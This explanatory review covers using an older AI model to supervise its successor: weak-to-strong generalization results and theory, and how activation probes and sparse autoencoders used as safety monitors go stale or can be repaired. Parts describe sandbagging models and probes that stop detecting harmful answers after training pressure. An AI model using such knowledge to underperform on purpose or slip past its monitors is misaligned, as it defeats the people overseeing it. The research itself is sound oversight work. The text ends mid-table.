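As a better test, the researchers took two methods that had done well on chat and applied them to maths and code, tasks for which the agents had not developed them. They adjusted the methods' settings but not their design. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human result. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code. Wen, Qiu and colleagues put this down to its heavy reliance on the student's untrained judgement, which was much poorer on code than on maths.

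They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat answers people found more helpful. The score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. The technical report identifies the method as the EM posterior, which had scored 0.78, although Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective. The trial therefore doesn't show how well the top-scoring methods would have done.

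The researchers suspect that they did not draw out the student's knowledge well enough. They had the untrained model choose between two answers with a single token, and its preferences were too weak to correct the labels. Letting it reason before answering might have worked better, but they haven't tried this. The failures on code and in production thus have a similar cause. A method that uses the student's preferences to correct the teacher will work only where those preferences are already clear and accurate.

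Relying on the student is also risky when its judgement needs correcting. In these experiments, the student's opinion was a good guide to the right answer, and giving it more weight raised the score. But if a developer wants an older model to correct a successor's bad tendencies, a method that discounts the teacher whenever the student confidently disagrees could discount the labels needed to correct them. This problem wouldn't show up in PGR unless the test included questions on which the successor's own judgement was bad.

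### How real succession differs

A successor might be very good at predicting its teacher's answers, because an older chatbot's answers are all over the internet and some will probably end up in the successor's pretraining data. The student can then fit the labels by imitating the teacher instead of using its own greater ability. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme version by including the teacher's label in every question, which made imitation trivial. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. Real successors won't see the label in the question, and in the ordinary experiments larger students copied fewer of their teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did. This is only partly reassuring, because the students in those experiments had no particular reason to be familiar with their teachers.

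Pretraining could also have made the experiments too easy because GPT-4 had almost certainly read many questions like those in the tests, along with good human answers. A future model might have seen no such examples of its most important abilities. To check whether this explained the results, the OpenAI team ran a similar experiment on image recognition. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were classifiers built on DINO models, which learn from pictures without labels. AlexNet got 56.6% of the test images right and the stronger student got 64.2%. The student's ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was 0.42. The weaker student had a higher PGR, 0.58, but an accuracy of only 60.7%, because its ceiling was lower. So weak labels can draw out abilities that a model never saw demonstrated in pretraining, at least in image recognition.

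#### When there are no correct labels

The student never trains on correct labels, but researchers still need them to train the teacher, set the ceiling, and find out which methods work. Burns and colleagues checked their results against correct answers many times while developing their methods, although they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process. Anthropic's agents depended on such checks throughout. If a successor does work that nobody can grade, its developer can't compute a PGR and may not know whether the training succeeded. EleutherAI concluded that weak-to-strong training doesn't solve the oversight problem by itself, because someone still has to verify the outcome with a signal more reliable than the weak teacher's.

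One reply is that a capable model may need no outside labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label its own training data by searching for a set of labels that fit together. They scored each set as

U = αP − I

where P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I counts logical contradictions (such as marking two different answers to one sum as correct), and α balances the two. On checking maths solutions and spotting common misconceptions, training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones. The researchers also used the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it matched a version trained with Anthropic's usual human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower ones on maths and coding.

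Self-made labels do not work on every task, which could leave a role for the older model as a labeller. The same researchers built a task on which self-made labels had to fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and the model's own labels did no better than chance because nothing in the poems could reveal this preference. Outside labels carry information about what people want, and an older model that has already learned its developer's preferences could supply it.

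Self-labelling is also less dependable than these results suggest. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test datasets are too convenient, and they built harder ones. In some, a feature unrelated to the truth was more prominent than the truth itself, such as a note that a character agreed with one of the solutions. In others, nearly all the training examples were of one kind, such as safe computer commands with few or no malicious ones. One dataset mixed maths with political claims that have no correct answer. They tested several methods that use no labels and others that train on easy labelled examples with the aim of generalising to hard ones. None was reliable, and combining them only partly helped. An older model reviewing its successor's behaviour would face similar conditions,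 since misbehaviour is rare and some cases are open to dispute.

Another way around the problem is to ask the weaker model for comments instead of labels. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a method in which the strong model answers a question and the weak model criticises the answer. A frozen copy of the strong model is shown the criticism, and the model in training learns to respond as that copy would, without seeing the criticism itself. The critic doesn't have to know the right answer or even say whether the strong model's answer is correct, but its comments must be useful and not misleading, which a much weaker model can't always manage.

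#### Different errors and different gaps

The teachers in these experiments made mistakes because they were small. A future overseer might be highly capable but make more systematic errors, perhaps because it learned from people who shared a blind spot, or because it accepted a persuasive but wrong answer. Burns and colleagues created artificial label sets with the same overall accuracy but different patterns of error, and found that the PGR varied widely between them. A good result with one kind of weak teacher is therefore limited evidence about another. To check how well the setup reflects human supervision, they suggested having children of about eight or nine label data for the strongest models.

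A developer would normally pair a model with its immediate successor, and the gap between them would be much smaller than the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The chess results suggest that a smaller gap helps, but it also leaves less to gain. The confidence loss, which produced the most striking improvement in the OpenAI study, did not help at small gaps, so that improvement might not carry over to successive models.

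The experiments also assume that the student does its best. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reports that weak supervision can restore the performance of models that researchers trained to underperform, provided the models can't tell training from real use.

### Choosing the teacher

A developer with several retired models has to choose one to do the labelling. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that the most accurate model can be the wrong choice, because a teacher's value depends on which of its errors the student inherits.

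Imagine a student that can only draw straight lines through data. If the teacher's errors zigzag around the truth, the student can't follow them and largely averages them out. If the teacher's answers are tilted slightly to one side, the student will copy the tilt. For the simplest kind of student that Li and Cai analyse,

student's error = A + ‖Pe‖²

where A is the error that the student would make even with correct labels, e is the teacher's error, and P keeps only the part of that error which the student is able to reproduce. Say A is 1. One teacher has a squared error of 5, of which the student can reproduce 1, and another has a squared error of only 3, of which the student can reproduce 2.5. The student ends up with an error of 2 if it learns from the less accurate teacher and 3.5 if it learns from the more accurate one.

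Collecting more unlabelled data won't help determine which teacher is better. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the questions, the labels from both teachers and the resulting students are all identical, yet the best mixture gives the first teacher a weight of 5/8 in one case and 3/8 in the other. The situations differ only in the correct answers, which the data don't include. A small number of correct labels is enough to choose a mixture. The expected loss from choosing the wrong one is at most about v²(m − 1)/n, where m is the number of teachers, n is the number of correctly labelled examples and v² reflects how noisy those examples are. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the student. With three teachers, 200 examples and v² equal to 1, it is 2/200, or 0.01.

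Accuracy may still be a reasonable guide in practice. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a student that learns during training how much weight to give each of several weak teachers. It typically gave the most weight to the best performer, without being told which one that was. This is consistent with the proof, which shows only that accuracy and unlabelled data can mislead. In a simulation by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure.

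The proofs cover only students that learn linearly, such as a simple classifier on top of a fixed network, and the experiments all use artificial data. Full training of a language model is not linear, so the figure of 200 examples is only a rough guide to how many the check might need. A developer could run the check without relying on the theory by training a small trial student on each old model's labels and comparing the students on a few hundred questions that people have answered carefully.

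## Why a student can surpass its teacher, and when it copies the errors

Theoretical work since 2024 explains weak-to-strong generalization largely by which of the teacher's errors the student can learn. Almost all of it analyses models far simpler than a chatbot, but it gives fairly precise conditions under which a weaker model's labels help or mislead.

### How bad labels can point to the right task

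Burns and colleagues suggested that a pretrained model may need weak labels only to identify which task to do. The model already encodes properties, which theorists call *features*, such as a sentence's tone and perhaps whether it is true. Training then largely picks out the features relevant to the task.

Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 statements as true or false and gets 20% of them wrong at random. If the student has a feature that tracks truth, that feature will agree with about 800 of the labels. An unrelated feature will agree with about 500, give or take 16. The right feature stands out, and a student that relies on it alone will answer almost everything correctly despite the wrong labels.

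Now suppose the teacher makes the same number of mistakes, but on exactly the statements that contain a negation. If the student also has a feature for negation, the rule "use the truth feature, but reverse it for negated statements" matches all 1,000 labels, and the student will probably learn it. The teacher is 80% accurate in both cases, but the student ends up near 100% in the first case and at 80% in the second.

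### The misfit inequality

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of this idea for tasks where the answer is a number, such as how soluble a molecule is. The error is the average squared difference from the correct answer. The student keeps its pretrained features fixed and learns only how to combine them. Under certain assumptions,

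student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement

where the disagreement, or *misfit*, is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's once training is over. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15.

In the proof, each possible set of answers to all the questions is a point in space, and the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their answers. Let g be the correct answers, t the teacher's and s the student's. The set V contains all the answers the student can produce by combining its features. Training moves the student to the point of V closest to t, called the *projection* of t onto V. The proof requires V to contain g and to be *convex*, which means that a straight line between any two points of V stays inside V.

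1. Because s and g are both in V, so is every point on the line between them. The point a fraction λ of the way along is s + λ(g − s).
2. No point of V is closer to t than s is, so ‖t − s‖² ≤ ‖t − s − λ(g − s)‖².
3. Expanding the right-hand side and cancelling gives 2(t − s)·(g − s) ≤ λ‖g − s‖². This holds however small λ is, so (t − s)·(g − s) ≤ 0. The lines from s to t and from s to g therefore meet at a right angle or a wider one.
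4. Expanding the teacher's error gives ‖t − g‖² = ‖t − s‖² + ‖g − s‖² − 2(t − s)·(g − s). The last term can only add to the total, so ‖t − g‖² ≥ ‖t − s‖² + ‖g − s‖².

This is Pythagoras' theorem with an inequality, and subtracting ‖t − s‖² from both sides gives the result. If the student can use any linear combination of its features, V is flat and the angle is exactly 90 degrees, so the student's error in the example is exactly 0.15. This fits the experiments by Charikar and colleagues on artificial data, molecular properties and the scoring of essays and reviews, where the student's gain was close to its disagreement with the teacher.

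The theorem assumes nothing about the teacher, which can be wrong in any way. The guarantee is not a reason to maximise disagreement, because it covers only a student that matches its teacher's labels as closely as its features allow. Any disagreement that remains is the teacher's error that the student could not reproduce.

### What fails without each assumption

With no assumptions, the disagreement says much less. The triangle inequality then gives only

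(√0.20 − √0.05)² ≤ student's error ≤ (√0.20 + √0.05)²

so the student's error could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.45, and the student could easily be worse than its teacher.

The most important assumption is that the student's features can express the correct answers. If they can't, the student may disagree with its teacher because the teacher is right. Charikar and colleagues showed this by having the stronger model teach the weaker one. The disagreement then measured how much accuracy the student had lost. They also proved a version of the theorem for a student that can only approximate the truth. If the smallest error it could achieve is ε, the bound loosens by an amount proportional to √ε. When ε is 0.01, this is on the order of 0.1, enough to cancel the gain of 0.05 in the example.

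For students that learn linearly, Li and Cai give an exact formula:

gain = (the part of the teacher's error that the student cannot express) − A

where A is again the error that the student would make with correct labels. The disagreement mixes these two quantities together. In the pair of situations that Li and Cai built to look identical without correct answers, the disagreement between the first teacher and its student is 1 both times. The student's error is 3 lower than the teacher's in one situation and 1 higher in the other.

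Convexity holds if the developer trains only the student's last, linear layer, but it generally fails if the developer trains the whole network, as is usual for language models. For example, suppose the correct answer is 0, the teacher outputs 2, and the student can output only 0 or 3. The student will output 3, which is closer to 2. The teacher's squared error is 4 and the squared disagreement is 1, so the inequality would cap the student's squared error at 3, but it is actually 9. This failure may matter less in practice. When Charikar and colleagues made V non-convex by adding three common nonlinear functions to the student's output, the gain still followed the disagreement.

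The student must also find the closest point for the whole population of questions, but it sees only a limited sample. In Charikar and colleagues' bound, the extra error from this shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels. The test questions must also come from the same population as the training questions, since the distances in the proof are averages over that population.

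These gaps show up in the molecular experiments. Charikar and colleagues ranked eight teachers by their error minus the disagreement, which should be an upper limit on the student's error. On one dataset the lowest value was 0.90, but the student's real error was 1.07. On another it was −0.89, which is impossible because an error can't be negative. The ranking was more useful than the values. The top-ranked teacher produced the best student on two of the three datasets. On the third, its student had an error of 5.00, while the best student had 3.84. The ranking requires correct answers, because it uses the teacher's error.

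Finally, the theorem is about squared error, whereas most labelling for oversight is classification, such as harmful or harmless. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended it to cross-entropy:

XE(truth, student) ≤ XE(truth, teacher) − KL(student, teacher)

XE is cross-entropy, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The order of KL's arguments matters. The proof assumes that the student minimises KL with its own probabilities first, but ordinary training puts the teacher's first. Standard classifiers also don't meet the convexity requirement, so Mulgund and Pabbaraju had the student average the outputs of many small classifiers. About 100 were enough for the theory to match their experiments. The result guarantees better probabilities on average,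 which usually but not always means more correct answers.

### Errors that the student's features leave out

The misfit inequality puts a number on the gain only after training. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tried to predict it from the two models' internal representations. They separate each model's *principal* features, the strong and consistent patterns that carry over to new questions, from a remainder that is useful mainly for memorising training examples. Their main theorem compares a student trained on the teacher's labels with the same student trained on correct ones. The average squared difference between the two is approximately

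‖P_s (I − P_w) y‖² / n

where y is the list of n correct answers. P_w keeps the part of those answers that the teacher can express through its principal features, so (I − P_w)y is what the teacher gets wrong. P_s then keeps the part of those errors that the student can express through its own principal features. The student copies that part and loses the rest.

Xue and colleagues work through a small example. The correct answer y varies randomly around zero with an average square of 1. The student has a feature equal to y, while the teacher has only a mixture of y and an unrelated noise z, also with an average square of 1. With their mixing parameter at 0.6, the teacher does best by answering

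0.6y + √0.24 · z

The teacher's answers are 40% too small, which adds 0.4² = 0.16 to the squared error, and they contain noise, which adds 0.24, for a total of 0.40. The student has no principal feature for z, so it drops the noise, but it can easily express the 40% shrinkage and copies it in full, which leaves an error of 0.16. If the student had the same contaminated feature as its teacher, its error would also be 0.40.

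The student in this example fits the teacher's training labels almost perfectly, including the noise. It memorises the noise using features that have almost no effect on new questions, which is called *benign overfitting*. A developer who compared the two models only on the training questions would wrongly conclude that the student had become a copy of its teacher.

Xue and colleagues turned the theorem into a score that can be computed without correct answers. They tested it on 150 small transformers teaching a chemistry model and on groups of 22 and 28 language models, each teaching a larger one. The score correlated strongly with the student's error, even when they trained the whole student network, which the theory does not cover. This is consistent with Li and Cai's proof that unlabelled data can't show how good a teacher is, because the score also relies on the assumption that the teacher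 is wrong because its features can't express the answer. It would miss a teacher that had good features but had learned the wrong thing from its training data.

An older model's labels can therefore be more useful when it represents things differently from its successor. A new architecture could make the older model's detectors useless but its labels more helpful. However, the successor must also have features that express the right answer, and models from successive generations may be too similar for the effect to be large.

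### What pretraining contributes

The theories above assume the student has good features. Two papers from 2026 study how pretraining provides these features and what happens when they change during training.

Yao and colleagues found in experiments that weak-to-strong generalization appears abruptly during pretraining. They also studied a model in which the correct answer depends only on how far an input lies along a single hidden direction, which the student has to find among d dimensions. If the student starts from a random direction, that direction is almost perpendicular to the right one. In 10,000 dimensions, the angle between them is typically within a degree of 90. Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier proof to show that, with a number of examples proportional to d, such a student makes essentially no progress even if every label is correct, so it would end up worse than the weak teacher.

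Pretraining gives the student a better starting point. Once it is close enough to the right direction, training on the teacher's labels pulls it closer, with a strength of at least

μr² − φr

where r is its distance from the right direction, μ describes how steeply the error falls towards that direction, and φ is the bias in the teacher's labels. The pull is sure to be positive only while r is greater than φ/μ. The student therefore improves at first and then stalls at a distance set by its teacher's bias. The proof guarantees this only if the student starts within between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees of the right direction, depending on the network's activation function, although in simulations it worked from as far as about 50 degrees.

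Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a two-layer student network that learns to predict a reward made up of several tasks. Pretraining has narrowed the feature for each task to a small group of s dimensions, but has not identified the feature itself. They prove that the student can find the feature for one task from the teacher's outputs using about s^(3/2) examples, however many dimensions the inputs have. With s equal to 100, that is about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. This supports the idea that weak labels elicit knowledge the student already partly has.

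The student's guaranteed accuracy in locating the feature is limited by the teacher's, so the proof doesn't show the student becoming more accurate than its teacher on that task. It does show that the student needs fewer examples than the teacher did and keeps what it knew about other tasks. Awano and Suzuki contrast this with ordinary fine-tuning, which makes the student forget tasks whose features resemble the new one. But the two procedures also differ in the inputs they use and in how they transform the labels, so the difference in forgetting may not come from the weak teacher.

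### Whether the student needs an advantage

In most of these accounts, the student has better features than its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) proves that a student can surpass its teacher without better features. The teacher and student are the same kind of linear model with the same p inputs, and both train until they fit their data exactly. The teacher learns from correct labels with noise added, and the student learns from the teacher's answers to m new questions.

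If m is at least p, the student can recover the teacher exactly, so it gains nothing. If m is smaller, the student recovers only part of the teacher, and on average it keeps more of what the teacher learned about directions in which the inputs vary a lot. What the teacher learned about directions with little variation may be mostly noise, so losing it can help. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the student loses signal and noise in the same proportion and does not improve on the teacher. If the variation falls off gradually across directions, the student improves for any m below p that grows in proportion to p. If it falls off faster, m must also exceed a threshold.

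Zeinalpour and Najafi gave the student more features than its teacher and found that whichever was scarcer, features or labels, filtered out the teacher's errors. If labels are scarce, the student improves on its teacher only when the number of labels is within a certain range. If features are scarce, the student needs more than a minimum number of them, and extra labels either help or do no harm. If both are plentiful, it copies the teacher exactly. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's gain, even though the student was much larger than its teacher. So a developer shouldn't assume that labelling more data with an old model is always better.

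The potential gain is clearest in *random-feature networks*, which have two layers and train only the second. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that the student's error can scale as the square of the teacher's. Ignoring constants, a teacher with an error of 0.1 would produce a student with an error of 0.01. No student in this setting can improve on this scaling. But the result applies to one especially simple type of target. For more complicated targets, or if training stops at a different time, the improvement may be smaller or disappear.

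*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) divides the teacher's error into *variance*, which depends on the particular data the teacher was trained on, and *bias*, which would remain after averaging over many such datasets. Whenever variance dominates, a suitably trained student can improve faster with more data than its teacher. In some cases, the student reaches the best possible rate of improvement even though the teacher's variance doesn't shrink.

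### When the errors carry over

#### Systematic mistakes

In all these theories, a student can remove errors that look like noise to it, but it copies errors that follow a pattern it can express. For example, if a teacher gives every answer 40% too low, or labels all confident answers as correct, the student learns to do the same. More labels of the same kind make the pattern clearer but don't reveal that it is wrong.

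A few hundred correct labels can reveal a common pattern of this sort, but probably not a mistake that affects only rare cases, such as serious misbehaviour. The developer would have to look for those cases deliberately.

#### Spurious correlations and shifted data

A classifier trained to tell cows from camels may come to rely on the background, because most photographs of cows show grass and most of camels show sand. It then often fails on the minority of cows photographed on sand. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied what happens when the share of such minority examples differs between the teacher's training data and the data it labels for the student.

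In their linear model, both the teacher and the student pay a penalty for such correlations. If the two models encode the background in completely different ways, the penalties are proportional to

teacher: (test share − teacher's share)²

student: (student's share − teacher's share)²

Suppose the minority makes up 40% of the teacher's training data and 50% of the test. The teacher's penalty is 0.1² = 0.01. If the minority also makes up 40% of the student's data, the student's penalty is zero. If it makes up only 10%, the student's penalty is 0.3² = 0.09, nine times the teacher's. When the groups are different enough, this penalty outweighs everything the student gains elsewhere, and no amount of extra labelling helps. A fitted model is most reliable near the average of its training data. Farther away, its errors tend to go in the same direction, and the student learns those errors.

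If the teacher learned from biased data, giving the student more balanced data can make the student worse. Liu and colleagues saw this on four image datasets, where the student's gain shrank as the minority share in its data rose from its original level of 5% or less towards 50%. They partly fixed the problem by retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss that penalizes disagreement with wrong labels less severely, which improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. Their models were image classifiers with fixed features, so the size of the effect may differ in language models.

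An older overseer is likely to face this kind of shift, because its successor will attempt longer and harder tasks than the ones the overseer learned to judge. But the developer chooses which records the overseer labels, so it could have the overseer label only those that resemble its own training data and pay people to label the rest.

#### Predicting the teacher

By the projection argument, a student that can express its teacher's answers perfectly also gains nothing. The point t then lies inside V, so the closest point in V to t is t itself and the disagreement is zero. Burns and colleagues tested one case of this by putting the teacher's label into every question, and nearly all of the improvement vanished.

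The inequality requires features rich enough to express the truth but not the teacher's mistakes. But a more capable successor is likely to have features for both, especially if it has read much of its predecessor's writing. A developer may still be able to favour the truth by stopping training early or using fewer labels.

Developers can detect this failure by comparing the two models' answers to new questions, even without knowing which answers are correct. If the models hardly ever disagree, the student cannot be much better than its teacher. Frequent disagreement is harder to interpret, since the student may have corrected its teacher's mistakes or made new ones.

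## Detectors built on an older model's activations

Differences in how an older model and its successor represent concepts can make the older model's labels more useful to the successor, but they also make the older model's detectors harder to reuse. An old probe can work on the next model only if that model still encodes the concept and the developer can find where.

### Moved, lost or new

A successor may hold the same information as the older model in a different place. The concept may lie along a different direction in the activations or at a different layer, or the lists of activations may have a different length. Where the lengths match, many such changes of coordinates have the form

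a′ = Ma + c

Here a is the older model's activations on some input and a′ is the successor's. M is a matrix, a grid of numbers that rotates, stretches or mixes the entries of a, and c is a constant shift. If M is reversible, an exact repair exists. The developer replaces the old weights w and constant b with

w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw and b′ = b − w′ · c

and the repaired probe gives every input the score it had before.

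Even a shift can disable a detector. Suppose an old probe gives harmful requests scores around 3 and harmless ones scores around −3, and flags any score above 0. If the shift lowers every score by 5, the scores fall to around −2 and −8. The probe still ranks every harmful request above every harmless one, so its AUROC is still perfect, but it no longer flags anything.

M loses information if it gives the same output for inputs that the older model represented differently. For example, if M keeps the first number in a list and sets the second to zero, nothing computed from a′ can recover the second. To find out whether a concept has moved or disappeared, a developer can train a new probe on labelled examples run through the successor. If the new probe works and the old one doesn't, the concept has moved. If both fail, the information is gone or is no longer in a form that a simple probe can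 read.

A successor may also have concepts that the older model never had, so there are no old weights to translate for them. The fresh-probe test doesn't help much either, because the developer must already know the concept to label examples of it.

The network whose probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps still contained the information the probes had used. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports that a map of the form above restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. Fitting the map required only pairs of activations on the same inputs, not labels. Rotation alone was not enough, and a full repair also required stretching or mixing along about 16 to 64 directions.

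In the same paper, one training objective pulled a model's activations towards a simplified reconstruction of themselves, which removed content that probes had been able to read. Newly trained probes could not read it either. The model still predicted text as well as before, so ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the damage.

### How probes age

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested how often ordinary updates make probes stale. Duan trained probes on two open models, with about 2 and 7 billion parameters, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then froze the probes and ran them on updated versions of the models, in 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update, layer and training sample.

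Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely so that the model takes fewer resources to run, did little harm to most probes. Their AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases and never fell below 0.70, the threshold under which Duan counted a probe as unusable. Fine-tuning did far more damage, even though it only added a small set of weights to each model. Between 43% and 54% of probes lost at least 0.05 AUROC, depending on the method, and about one in seven became unusable.

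*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found a much more encouraging result after heavier training. The study covered four base models and two successors of each, the developer's chat version and a reasoning model made by distillation (here, training on text written by a stronger model). The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the old probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

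The geometry explains part of this. If a direction rotates by an angle θ, a fixed probe still captures cos θ of the separation between the two groups. For the distilled models that would be 82% to 86%, but the measured share was higher, at 88% to 98%. A modest loss of separation need not change AUROC much, because AUROC also depends on the spread within each group.

The choice of concept probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which some safe requests contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Duan's refusal probes used the same prompts and were the most stable of the four kinds: 7.9% of them lost 0.05 or more, compared with 57.1% of the personal information probes. So if one detector still works after an update, a developer can't assume that the others do too.

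A probe that still works after the model changes also keeps its faults. On a second benchmark, Tsatsos's probes flagged between 29% and 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful, which suggests that they were responding partly to how harmful a prompt sounded.

Duan then tried to repair the stale probes by running the same unlabelled prompts through the old and updated models and fitting a map between the two sets of activations. In a smaller grid of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and the maps repaired all of them. The standard was lenient, since a probe only had to recover half of its lost AUROC or get back above 0.70, but many recovered almost completely. For example, the personal-information probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Maps fitted on deliberately mismatched pairs made the probes perform worse, so the repair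 depended on matching the two models' encodings.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes frozen probes that stopped flagging harmful answers, although fresh probes still separated harmful answers from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90. This is weaker evidence about ageing because the researchers used the probe's own score as a training signal, which puts much more pressure on a detector than an ordinary update does.

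Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report that a toxic-comment classifier's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50 after its input rotated by about one degree. But they only simulated a model update, by perturbing one model's activations, and their figures are inconsistent. Adding random noise of size 0.02 to each of 896 numbers moves a vector of length 1 by about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6, which rotates it by roughly 31 degrees. They also report that AUROC collapsed when they shifted every input by the same amount, but such a shift should hardly affect the ranking that AUROC measures.

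The broken classifier was still more than 80% confident in 72% of its errors, and its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. A developer who monitored only confidence could easily miss such a failure. Detecting it requires examples with known answers, as it does for a reviewer that reads transcripts.

### Sparse autoencoders over five generations

A probe detects one property chosen in advance, while a *sparse autoencoder* learns to break activations into thousands of features, only a few of them active at once, and to rebuild the activations from those features. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as legal language or an expression of doubt. Working out what the features mean takes effort, so a developer would like to reuse them on the next model.

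Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* over five generations of two small models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They trained each generation only on text written by the previous one. For comparison, they trained a second line of models on the same amount of real text, about five million tokens per generation. Autoencoders trained before the first generation became steadily worse at rebuilding the activations of later ones, and the decline was greater in the line trained on model output. In Gemma, the decline was small at an early layer and largest at a late one.

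A two-dimensional case shows how an autoencoder goes stale. Suppose the activations vary with a variance of 4 along one direction and 1 across it, and the autoencoder can keep only one direction. It keeps the first, so its average squared error is 1. If a later generation's activations rotate by 30 degrees, the frozen autoencoder's error becomes

1 + (4 − 1) × sin² 30° = 1.75

while an autoencoder fitted to the new activations would still have an error of 1. The extra 0.75 is the cost of keeping the old one. Gupte and colleagues prove similar limits for any number of directions. If the activations had merely become more variable by the same amount in every direction, the best direction to keep would not have moved and the cost would be zero.

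Training the old autoencoders further on each generation's activations removed most of the damage to reconstruction but did not always restore the individual features. On Pythia, probes limited to the one, two or five most informative features still did worse than in the comparison line. Probes that used all the features did about as well as in that line, so the information was still there but spread over more features. On Gemma, retraining also repaired most of the damage to individual features.

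Good reconstruction can hide the problem because many sets of features rebuild the same activations. For example, an autoencoder could replace two features z₁ and z₂ with

(z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2

and lose nothing, but a signal that was only in z₁ would now be split between both. If someone had labelled z₁ "deception", that label would no longer be accurate after retraining. The developer would need to check the features' meanings again, which is much of the work it hoped to save.

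The experiment is more extreme than a normal succession. Training only on model output made the models worse. By the fifth generation, their perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 2.13 times that of the comparison line for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma. A real successor is usually better than its predecessor, and its representations may change in other ways.

### Describing inputs by their angles to shared examples

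Detectors are harder to transfer between models that don't share a base model. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) found that ordinary probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did no better than chance, even though the two models have the same number of layers and activation vectors of the same length.

Their alternative builds on a method published by Moschella and colleagues in 2023. It describes an input by how it relates to other inputs in the same model, and works like this:

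1. Choose a set of example inputs, called *anchors*. Bakker and Louizos used 300 for most tasks and 600 for safety monitoring.
2. Run the anchors through both models and store the activations. This step needs no labels.
3. For each new input, compute the angle between its activations a and the activations k of every anchor in the same model: angle = arccos(a · k / (‖a‖‖k‖)). With 300 anchors, this gives a list of 300 angles.
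4. Train a probe on the old model's angles, using labelled examples.
5. Apply the probe, unchanged, to the successor's angles.

The two models' activations can have different lengths because the probe uses only the angles. Bakker and Louizos also joined the activations from all layers into one list before measuring the angles, so they didn't have to match layers between the two models.

Suppose a model's activations have two dimensions, and an ordinary probe raises a flag when the first number is larger than the second. The successor encodes everything the same way, but rotated by 90 degrees.

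| | Old model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| New input | (0.87, 0.50) | (−0.50, 0.87) |
| Anchor 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Anchor 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Ordinary probe's score | 0.37 | −1.37 |
| Angle to anchor 1 | 30° | 30° |
| Angle to anchor 2 | 60° | 60° |

The ordinary probe flags the input in the old model but misses it in the successor. A probe that flags inputs closer to anchor 1 than to anchor 2 gives the same result in both models.

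Rotation preserves angles, but some other changes of coordinates alter them. If the successor instead doubled the second number in every list, the input would become (0.87, 1.00) and its angle to anchor 1 would grow from 30 to 49 degrees. The input would then be closer to anchor 2, and the probe would miss it. The method therefore works only to the extent that the two models arrange inputs in a similar pattern, which has to be tested.

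#### Results

For the question-answering and safety experiments, Bakker and Louizos used six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model was the target in turn, and the probes came from the other five. On MMLU, which contains exam-style questions, and TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the probe had to identify the correct answer from the activations just before the model responded. On the safety datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, it had to predict whether a separate safety model would classify the target's reply as unsafe. For mathematics, a separate pool of four models wrote solutions, and the probe used the first 128 tokens of each to predict whether the solution would be correct.

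The table gives AUROC for the two-choice versions of the questions. The last column is the share of the anchored probe's advantage over chance that remained after the move.

| Task | Ordinary probe trained on the target | Anchored probe trained on the target | Anchored probe from another model | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
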